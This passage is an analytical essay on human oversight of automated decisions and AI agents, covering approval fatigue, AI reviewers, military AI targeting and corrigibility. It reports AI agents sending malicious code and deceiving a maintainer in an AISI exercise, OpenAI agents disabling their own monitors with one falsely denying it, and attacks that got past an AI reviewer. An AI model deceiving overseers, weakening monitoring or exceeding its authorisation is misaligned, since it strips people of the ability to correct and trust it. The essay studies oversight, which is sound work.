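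Later trials of human reviewers have strengthened the already strong case against a veto for everyone, but the case against appeals is weaker. Better training data will not fix a false entry in one person's record, and an audit may never find it. Often only the person affected knows about the error. Much of the Elizabeth Taylor problem also disappears if the appeal depends on something staff can verify, such as whether a payslip is missing.

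The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses Huq's emphasis on better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) finds that the European right to a human decision has achieved none of its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency by other means.

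However, a right may gain legal recognition even if its philosophical basis has gaps. According to Shany (2023), new human rights have been justified in practice by moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. Human review has a lot of political support.

### Someone who can answer for the outcome and explain it

People who lose a benefit usually want to know why, and want someone to be answerable if the reason is bad. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they cared far more about where the data came from than about who or what made the decision, so having a human sign off would have addressed the lesser of their concerns.

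A person may also sign a decision without being able to explain it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, using hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review and sign each draft, and the state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes, a referee could read the AI's reasons but could hardly work out their own. Crootof and colleagues use the term "post hoc rationalization" for an explanation that a person invents after the decision.

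Huq points out that officials often give no reasons, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that the designers of an algorithm already had reasons for building it as they did. But a designer's reasons for a rule do not show a particular claimant why it applied to her or whether it used the right facts.

A person can explain a system's decision without having a veto over it, provided they know how the system reached it and have time to answer questions. Closing a responsibility gap does not require a veto either, because responsibility for the outcome can rest with the official who chose the system and can withdraw it. It is often fairer to hold that official responsible than the reviewer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a case in which a doctor judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. The veto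 has moved responsibility for the tool's safety from its developer to the doctor, whichever way the doctor decides.

Criminal sentencing is the clearest exception. Crootof and colleagues suggest that judges might keep a central role even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately. A sentence is partly a public judgment on what someone did, so the person who explains it should also have decided it. This is a reason to give judges more than a veto over the machine's proposal, since a judge who only approves proposals has not really made the judgment.

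### The ability to contest

Accurate decisions can still leave people without a say. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that classifies benefit claims correctly under a rule that claimants have no meaningful way to challenge. More reliable AI would not remove the need for review and recourse, because these also let people see and revise a rule's assumptions.

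Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside regulation of the system as a whole. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that people need evidence to use such a right. Although nobody can cross-examine an algorithm, it is possible to test one by changing a single input and seeing how that affects the score, without learning the developer's secrets.

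Elena, whose loan application scored 38 when she needed 50, could ask the bank to rerun it with her three missing salaries included. If the score rises to 61, she has shown that the omission caused the refusal and that the software can misread payslips. The bank should then search for other applicants with missing salaries. This partly answers Huq's worry about who appeals, because one confident applicant's success can help people who never complained.

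Contesting a decision requires an appeal, and contesting a rule requires someone with power over the system, but neither requires a reviewer for every case. A little evidence suggests that people see it this way too. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the ability to contest decisions made a process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

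### Keeping the skill to withdraw a system

The power to switch a system off is of little use if nobody else can do its work. In the example of 10,000 decisions a year, a pause leaves staff with 200 decisions a week. At half an hour each, these take 100 hours, which requires roughly three full-time employees who still know how to do the work. If the organisation has none, its managers have only formal control, because switching the system off would leave nobody to make the decisions.

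Going back to manual operation can be dangerous. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode. Crootof and colleagues explain that he did not know this removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer steering between stations without realising it. The ship seemed impossible to steer, and it hit another vessel, killing ten sailors.

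A veto is a poor way to preserve skill, because approving a machine's answers gives staff little practice in finding their own. They would learn more by deciding some cases unaided. If staff are wrong 6% of the time and the software 2%, having staff decide 500 of the 10,000 cases adds 20 errors a year, compared with 150 for the veto. The organisation can reduce those errors by running the software on the same cases afterwards and reviewing any where the two disagree. The comparison would also show whether either is getting worse. Staff should also occasionally rehearse a full withdrawal of the software, because deciding 500 cases spread over a year does not prepare them to decide 200 in one week.

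### Who pays for the principle?

If an organisation keeps a human veto that adds 150 errors a year, 150 more people get the wrong decision. Some lose a benefit or receive the wrong treatment so that others can feel that a human was in charge. They did not choose the principle, and they will rarely find out that it harmed them. In medicine, patients might even pay extra for the veto. Wachter has predicted that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* disagrees, and if it is right, those patients would be paying extra for worse diagnoses.

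Defenders of human control can reply that counting errors is too narrow a way to compare humans with AI. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who want to replace flawed human judgment tend to overlook. This is a good reason to doubt some error counts, but it does not lessen the harm to a patient whose doctor overrode a correct diagnosis.

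A more direct reply is that the 150 errors are acceptable in exchange for protection against a mass failure. Everyone who deals with the system runs the risk of such a failure, so it may be fair for everyone to run a slightly higher risk of an ordinary mistake. This argument works only if the protection justifies the errors, and sampling provides more protection with fewer errors.

People could also choose for themselves whether to keep human control. In *Community perspectives on health AI*, one participant wanted the patient, or the patient's representative, always to make the final decision. A patient may prefer that a doctor can veto an AI's diagnosis, even knowing that the veto makes a correct diagnosis less likely, and the patient suffers most of the harm from a mistake. A defendant's preference for a human judge is different, because a mistaken release may harm somebody else.

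Criminal law is a precedent for accepting errors on principle. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt lets some guilty people go free in order to protect the person on trial, who has the most to lose. The same reasoning supports one-way overrides, in which reviewers can overturn accusations and refusals but not approvals. Reviewers' mistakes may still harm other people, so the case for even this limited veto is strongest where the person accused would be harmed much more than they would.

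Communities sometimes choose human control even when it produces worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and went back to having people choose where to look, which had a far lower success rate. Huq presents this as a warning. Residents may have wanted something the success rate did not measure, such as certainty about their own pipes. Yet some households presumably kept defective pipes for longer as a result, whether or not they had supported the change. The city could have used the tool to decide where to dig first and given every resident the right to request an inspection.

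## Human approval and interruption of AI agents

Someone who oversees an AI agent faces a stream of small actions, most of which mean little on their own, whereas a clerk who reviews loan refusals sees one finished decision at a time. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a shop's payment page, the agent might read forty files, run tests, rewrite some code, download a software package and publish the new version. The programmer can influence this work at five points.

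| Point of control | What the person sees | What the person cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions | The tools, folders and accounts the agent may use | What the agent will try to do with them |
| Approving a request | One proposed action, often with the agent's reason for it | How the action fits with later steps, and whether the stated reason is the real one |
| Watching | A fast stream of messages, commands and partial results | Work that scrolls past or that the agent hands to other agents |
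| Interrupting | The state of the work at that moment | Effects the agent has already had elsewhere |
| Reviewing the result | The finished work and the agent's summary | Abandoned attempts and side effects that the summary omits |

Even a single request can be hard to judge. An Anthropic employee asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account, and an automated check blocked it. A person reviewing the request would have had to know what that role allowed to notice the problem, because the request looked routine.

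Other dangers appear only when an agent's steps are considered together. For example, an agent might read a customer's file and later post an error report on a public website. Both steps are ordinary, but the report may contain the customer's address. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole course of action, rather than each step in isolation, should be standard.

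### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose the agent asks for approval 200 times a day and the programmer spends ten seconds on each request, or about 33 minutes a day. If one request in 500 is harmful, the programmer will see one every two and a half days on average, and will spend about 83 minutes approving harmless requests in that time. Spending a full minute on each request would take three hours and 20 minutes a day, which could easily cancel out the time the agent saves.

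Under these conditions, people tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer in the example would approve 99.8%.

A test with planted errors gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An AI reviewer, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed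 about five out of six.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic was also arguing for making the AI reviewer the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many safe commands each would have blocked.

If the same rates held for the programmer in the example, a working year of 250 days would bring 50,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The programmer would catch about 14 and the AI reviewer about 89. Adding the programmer's approvals to the AI review would take 139 hours a year and catch roughly one extra harmful request every two years, because the testers caught only six commands that the AI reviewer missed.

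People engage much more with plans. When Claude Code proposes a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans come up less often and concern what the user wants, which the user knows best. But many of these rejections are probably disagreements about design rather than danger. An agent may also depart from its plan, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

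### From approving to interrupting

Many users stop approving individual actions. By June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder,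 a technology news site, played down the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate was nearly double, but they still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

Users' reasons for interrupting an agent matter more than how often they do it. Anthropic reports that in 32% of cases users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic does not list preventing harm among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented some. The figures show that experienced users follow the agent's work, but provide little evidence that these users would catch a dangerous action in time.

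Interruption also depends on somebody watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones.

An agent can also stop to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The user doesn't have to watch for problems, but this works only if the agent recognises when it should ask.

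### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to get their own task done and also supervise the agent. The paper extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to this supervision, arguing that users who are out of practice and have lost track of the work approve requests more quickly.

Training could make this worse. If developers train the agent to treat approval as success, it learns to produce whatever people approve. Tired people approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so the next version may produce more of both, which makes scrutiny harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

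In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught less as a session went on, which supports the short-term part of the argument. The experiment does not show that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill. The evidence for that comes mainly from studies of deskilling in other kinds of work and from developers' own accounts of losing focus.

The proposed remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction.** Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind before a high-stakes approval.
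- **Fewer, larger decisions.** The agent completes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, while software checks whatever needs no judgment.
- **Monitoring the overseer.** The organisation tracks review times and rates of disagreement, and plants errors.
- **Training.** Users regularly do the task unaided and learn to notice when their own attention is fading.
- **Workload.** Overseers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
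- **Role design.** The organisation picks competent overseers who gain nothing from approving, and drops output targets that discourage scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures but did not test a combination. They admit that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse. Breaks and rotation can at best return people to how they performed at the start of a session, when Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands. Having people make fewer, larger decisions looks more promising because it changes what they have to judge. Role design is difficult for a programmer working alone, because the same person approves the agent's actions and wants the job finished.

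Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Claude Code's users have adapted by approving less often and interrupting more often, but it is unclear how much of this is skill and how much is giving up.

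Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second view, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong and that users rarely study them in detail. A better interface also doesn't reduce a workload that is too large for anyone to handle.

The third is that progress in alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen. They add that a common training method relies on people's ratings of the system's output, so it suffers when raters are tired or easily impressed. This reply is strong against training on approvals alone, but weaker against methods that use other evidence, such as independent checks of what the agent did.

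### An outsider who refused, and agents that did not ask

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was running a cybersecurity exercise with AI agents. One agent submitted malicious code to a public software project without authorisation and tried to deceive its maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, but no evidence of resulting harm.

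The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their developers' safety filters. AISI also could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

The maintainer was not the agent's overseer. AISI's staff learned of the activity from a general security alert, because they had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The maintainer was better placed than a user who approves an agent's requests, because they could inspect the code, knew the project, and did not need the agent to finish its task. But one refusal is little evidence of how often other maintainers would refuse. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

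Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, concludes that approvers need independent context rather than the agent's own account. Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 also support this advice. In each case, an agent weakened the systems that monitored it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

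OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" for the agents' behavior. It has not determined whether they were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The answer matters a great deal for training the next model, but either way, users gave an ordinary instruction and lost a protection without being asked. A user who relied on the second agent's report to review its work would have been misled. It is safer to keep monitors and records where the agent cannot change them, so that it cannot remove them however it interprets an instruction.

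### Alternatives to approving every step

The programmer could spend the same 33 minutes a day differently.

| Arrangement | Human decisions per day | Time for each | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every request | 200 | 10 seconds | Spot a rare harmful request in a routine stream |
| Narrow permissions | Few, mostly before work starts | Varies | Predict what the agent needs and what could go wrong |
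| Approve only irreversible actions | 1 or 2 | About 20 minutes | Understand one consequential action well |
| AI reviewer, with a human sample of five | 5 | About 7 minutes | Check the reviewer's work |
| Agent that accepts shutdown | Very few | Varies | Notice trouble and decide to stop |

**Narrow permissions** limit the harm an agent can do even if the user is not paying attention. An agent with only a copy of the shop's code, and no access to customer records or payments, cannot leak the records or send money. Wood has this kind of control in mind. AISI drew a similar lesson from its incident and now requires staff to justify giving agents internet access, instead of granting it by default.

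The limits are hard to choose. If they are too tight, the agent cannot do the job or keeps asking for more access, and the user may respond with a rule that allows almost everything. Permissions also need to be updated, since access that made sense for one task may be dangerous in the next.

**Approval only for irreversible actions** reduces the load most clearly. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 200 actions a day would include one or two irreversible ones. The programmer would have time to read the email, check the customer's order and decide whether to send it.

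An AI model estimated that 0.8% by judging each action in isolation, and about half of the actions came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Reversible actions can also do permanent harm. Making a private folder public takes a second to undo, but anyone who copied the files in the meantime still has them. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which actions count, and the software has to detect them reliably.

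**AI reviewers** can check every action without getting tired. Since August 2026, Claude Code has used one by default on several of its plans. The reviewer lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. The users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

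The AI reviewer also makes mistakes. At first it missed 12% of the attacks Apollo Research designed to get past it, and it missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The independent developer Simon Willison agrees that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

Some reviewers act too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

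The reviewer may also share the agent's faults. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how one of OpenAI's models reviewed tens of millions of interactions with the company's internal coding agents. A reader of OpenAI's account, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, asked why a model that had started to scheme would report itself. A reviewer model from a different developer might help if it has different blind spots.

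People can check the AI reviewer by sampling the actions it allows, but a single user will find almost nothing this way. If one action in 500 is harmful and the reviewer misses 11% of those, about one in 4,500 of the actions it allows is harmful. A programmer who examines five allowed actions a day would find a harmful one roughly every three and a half years. A company with 1,000 programmers could have dedicated staff examine 500 a day, and they would find a harmful one about every nine days, provided they recognised it. Sampling is therefore a job for the organisation, which can also direct its staff to the riskiest actions instead of choosing at random.

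Interruption would be dependable if AI models accepted being shut down. Researchers call an AI system's acceptance of correction, interruption and shutdown *corrigibility*. In September 2026 Microsoft published draft rules for its own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the code takes priority over users' preferences and particular tasks. The code also forbids the models to use deception, collusion or other means to escape the control of the people authorised to direct, change or switch them off.

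That order of priority is relevant to OpenAI's two cases. An agent that followed it would not treat a routine coding instruction as a reason to weaken its monitoring, because human control would come first. But the code states what Microsoft wants, and a model may not behave that way. There are no results yet, because Microsoft intends the code to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

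Even when an agent reliably accepts shutdown, people must still do the hardest part, which is knowing when to stop it and what stopping it will do. A user who is asleep, or who trusts a false report, will not stop the agent. An agent that halts halfway through paying a company's suppliers may have sent some of the money without recording it, and someone then has to work out who has been paid.

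## What the weapons debate teaches about controlling capable AI

The campaigners who introduced the concept of meaningful human control in 2013 feared weapons that would choose and attack targets alone. But in three recent controversies over military AI, the software advised people, who kept the final decision. Much of the AI that people now use at work has a similar role, and these cases test whether leaving the final decision to a human is enough for meaningful control.

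### Approval without control in Gaza

Lavender is an AI system that the Israeli army reportedly used early in the Gaza war to identify suspected members of Hamas. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, although there was evidence that up to 10% of them were wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites this as a case of people relying too heavily on AI. One officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The army disputed the account, saying that its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

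If the officers' account is right, they could reject a target, so they had some power. But checking for a man's voice catches only cases where the system has picked a woman. It can't show that a man merely shares a name with a fighter or now carries a fighter's old phone. The officers had substantive control over one kind of error and only formal control over the rest.

Suppose the system names 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each name checking only that the target is male, the work takes about five and a half hours and leaves 80 errors. The army can still truthfully say that a person approved every target. Whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough had more influence over those 80 cases than the officer who approved them.

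### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, they did so with help from the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for intelligence and command. Within a month, the number of targets struck had reached 13,000. A strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

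The cause is less certain. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and by September the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). But officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. According to press reports, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site.

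A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each reviewer could have had longer than that, because many people can work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the list in advance. But the total work grows with the list. If it takes two hours to verify a target properly, 1,000 targets need 250 people for an eight-hour day. An army cannot train enough reviewers to keep up if software doubles the list overnight. Even if 99% of the targets were correct, about ten would be wrong on the first day and 130 by the end of the month.

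Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that this makes meaningful human control harder to ensure. But more time might not have saved the school. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. A reviewer could have studied that record for an hour and found nothing wrong, because finding the error required looking at a recent picture of the site.

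### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, the American military prepared to act on a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this on CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays more of CNN's account. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the findings. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air, and troops were preparing to board, when a closer review exposed the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war".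 It is not publicly known why the chatbot made the mistake, what exposed it, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

People would have made every decision in the boarding operation. Even with the authority, time and training to decide well, they could have boarded the wrong ship because the report they relied on was wrong. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

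Yet a review did stop this operation. It must have drawn on something besides the report, such as the manifest, because the report would have repeated the error. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also had other information in 1983, when a computer wrongly reported an American missile launch. He doubted the alarm partly because it showed only a handful of missiles and ground radar had not confirmed it. People who cite Petrov as a reason to keep a human in the loop should also ask what evidence that human will have.

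### One phrase, several promises

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent giving two different standards for "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first standard covers every decision but requires only involvement, while the second requires more but only for "major" actions, which he did not define.

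China's account was different again. Beijing said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This wording is not limited to military decisions, and "control" normally means more than involvement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

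The officers who approved Lavender's targets were "involved", as were the commanders who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship and, if Petraeus is right, whoever approved the strike on Minab. Bessent's first standard would have permitted all three. The same two countries made a narrower and much clearer statement in 2024, that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A government can tell whether it has kept that promise, but the promise offers no protection against a false warning that leads a person to launch them.

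### Control before anyone pulls the trigger

If the last decision comes too late or depends on bad information, people have to exercise control earlier. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, argues this in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. She imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle 15 seconds away from a residential area and prompts its operator to approve a strike before the vehicle gets there. The drone fires while the operator is still deliberating, and six civilians die.

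Developers had built a drone that could fire without an answer, and a planner had approved its use in that area, though public attention would fall on the operator. Trabucco divides control into three stages: design, operational planning, and the engagement itself. Designers also influence the engagement through how the screen presents information. An operator may respond differently to "95% likely to be an enemy" than to "5% likely not to be", though the two mean the same. Trabucco does not claim that control at all three stages would necessarily amount to meaningful human control.

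Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended limits on the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, and on how long, how widely and in what situations it may operate. A simple model shows why such limits are a form of control. Let *r* be the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour that would fool a weapon's sensors, *A* the area it searches and *T* the time it searches for. On average it will meet

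*N* = *r* · *A* · *T*

such vehicles. Suppose *r* is 0.1. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for six minutes meets 0.01 of them on average, a risk of about 1%. One that searches 20 square kilometres for ten hours meets 20. The sensors and the commander are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from limits that somebody set before launch.

General AI has counterparts to each of these forms of control.

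| Stage | Weapon | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What the sensors can recognise; what the weapon does if nobody answers | What the model learns and refuses; what an agent does if nobody answers |
| Testing | Trials in conditions like those of use | Tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Permission | Legal review; a commander's choice of where to use it | A developer's decision to release the model or use it internally |
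| Limits | Area, duration, types of target | Accounts, tools, spending, running time, number of copies |
| Afterwards | Investigation of who and what the weapon hit | Logs, incident reports, withdrawal of the model |

The last stage is easy to neglect. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

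After the Minab strike, Palantir, which makes Maven's software, upgraded it to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, and the American command for the region expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks could work on 1,000 targets as easily as on ten, but they will catch an outdated record only if they compare it with newer information.

### Where the comparison fails

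A weapon has a narrow task, so its makers can list most of the ways it might go wrong and cover many of them in trials. The same chatbot might draft a birthday speech and an intelligence report, and nobody can test it for every use its owners will find. An agent with internet access also has no search area, as a weapon does. Its users have to limit what it can reach instead, and one overlooked password may give it access beyond that limit.

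The law of war also requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Trabucco points out that this law does not explicitly require human control, but it gives reviewers standards to test a weapon against. Laws on data protection, medicine and high-risk AI cover parts of what a general-purpose AI system does, but no agreed body of law covers all of it. People who want such a system to track the relevant human reasons must first decide which reasons those are, with much less precedent to guide them.

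The third difference seems the most serious. Unlike a guided missile, an AI agent can misreport its own actions, as one of OpenAI's agents did when it falsely denied having weakened its own monitoring. The drone's designer can also mislead an operator through a badly chosen display, but the display is fixed and others can inspect it, whereas a capable AI can choose what to tell each overseer on each occasion. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

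These problems weaken early control as well as final approval, because design and testing depend on knowing what the system will do. They weaken limits on access least, because those limits hold regardless of the system's goals or how well it writes.

### Tracking, alignment and corrigibility

Researchers who work on capable AI usually speak of alignment, which is a property of the AI. The Delft theory's tracking condition sounds similar, but it applies to the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures.

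A model can match its makers' intentions without the whole system tracking human reasons, and the reverse is also possible. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. If so, Maven may have matched its makers' intentions well while the arrangement around it failed to respond to the presence of a school. A model with bad goals, on the other hand, might do no harm inside an arrangement that gives it little access and checks its work against independent evidence. The whole system could then track human reasons even though the model does not.

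Corrigibility is narrower than either. A corrigible system stops when the responsible people tell it to, even if they are wrong, but it does not have to carry out every order. A drone that refuses to attack a school is still corrigible, but only if it returns when its operators recall it, even when staying would protect the school.

### A good system that nobody can stop

Imagine an AI that runs a country's power grid exactly as people would want on reflection. It keeps hospitals supplied, shares out shortages fairly and never lies. Nobody can switch it off, because it overrules any command that would leave people worse off. (If it were aligned with what people *intend*, rather than with what they value, it would stop whenever they seriously intended it to, and the puzzle would not arise.)

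Whether this system is under meaningful human control depends on the account.

| Account | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of normative reasons, plus tracing | Yes, if a suitable person understands the system and accepts responsibility | It responds to what people ought to want |
| Tracking of motivating reasons, plus tracing | No | If people decided to stop it, it would carry on |
| The four design properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | No | People must be able to overrule it |
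| Wood's limits set in advance | Only if people chose the limits and understood the remaining risk | A missile in flight can meet this standard, but an open-ended system probably cannot |
| Corrigibility as a requirement for control | No | It does not accept shutdown |

The "yes" in the first row is harder to justify than it looks. Tracing requires someone who is at least in a position to understand what the system can do, and even the developers of a very capable AI may not be. Without such a person, the system also fails the Delft theory's test for meaningful human control, however well it behaves.

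The example also assumes that the system is well aligned, which nobody could take for granted with a real one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the system is badly misaligned and would harm 10,000 people, and that operators with an off switch would use it in time to save half of them. The switch would then save 100 people on average (0.02 × 5,000), so it is worth having unless mistaken shutdowns would harm more people than that. If the chance of misalignment were 0.01%, the switch would save only half a person on average, and mistaken shutdowns could easily do more harm. The case for an off switch on a well-behaved system therefore depends on how strong the evidence for its alignment is.

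### How little the evidence can rule out

The evidence is still weak. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to run through a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge. It rates the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

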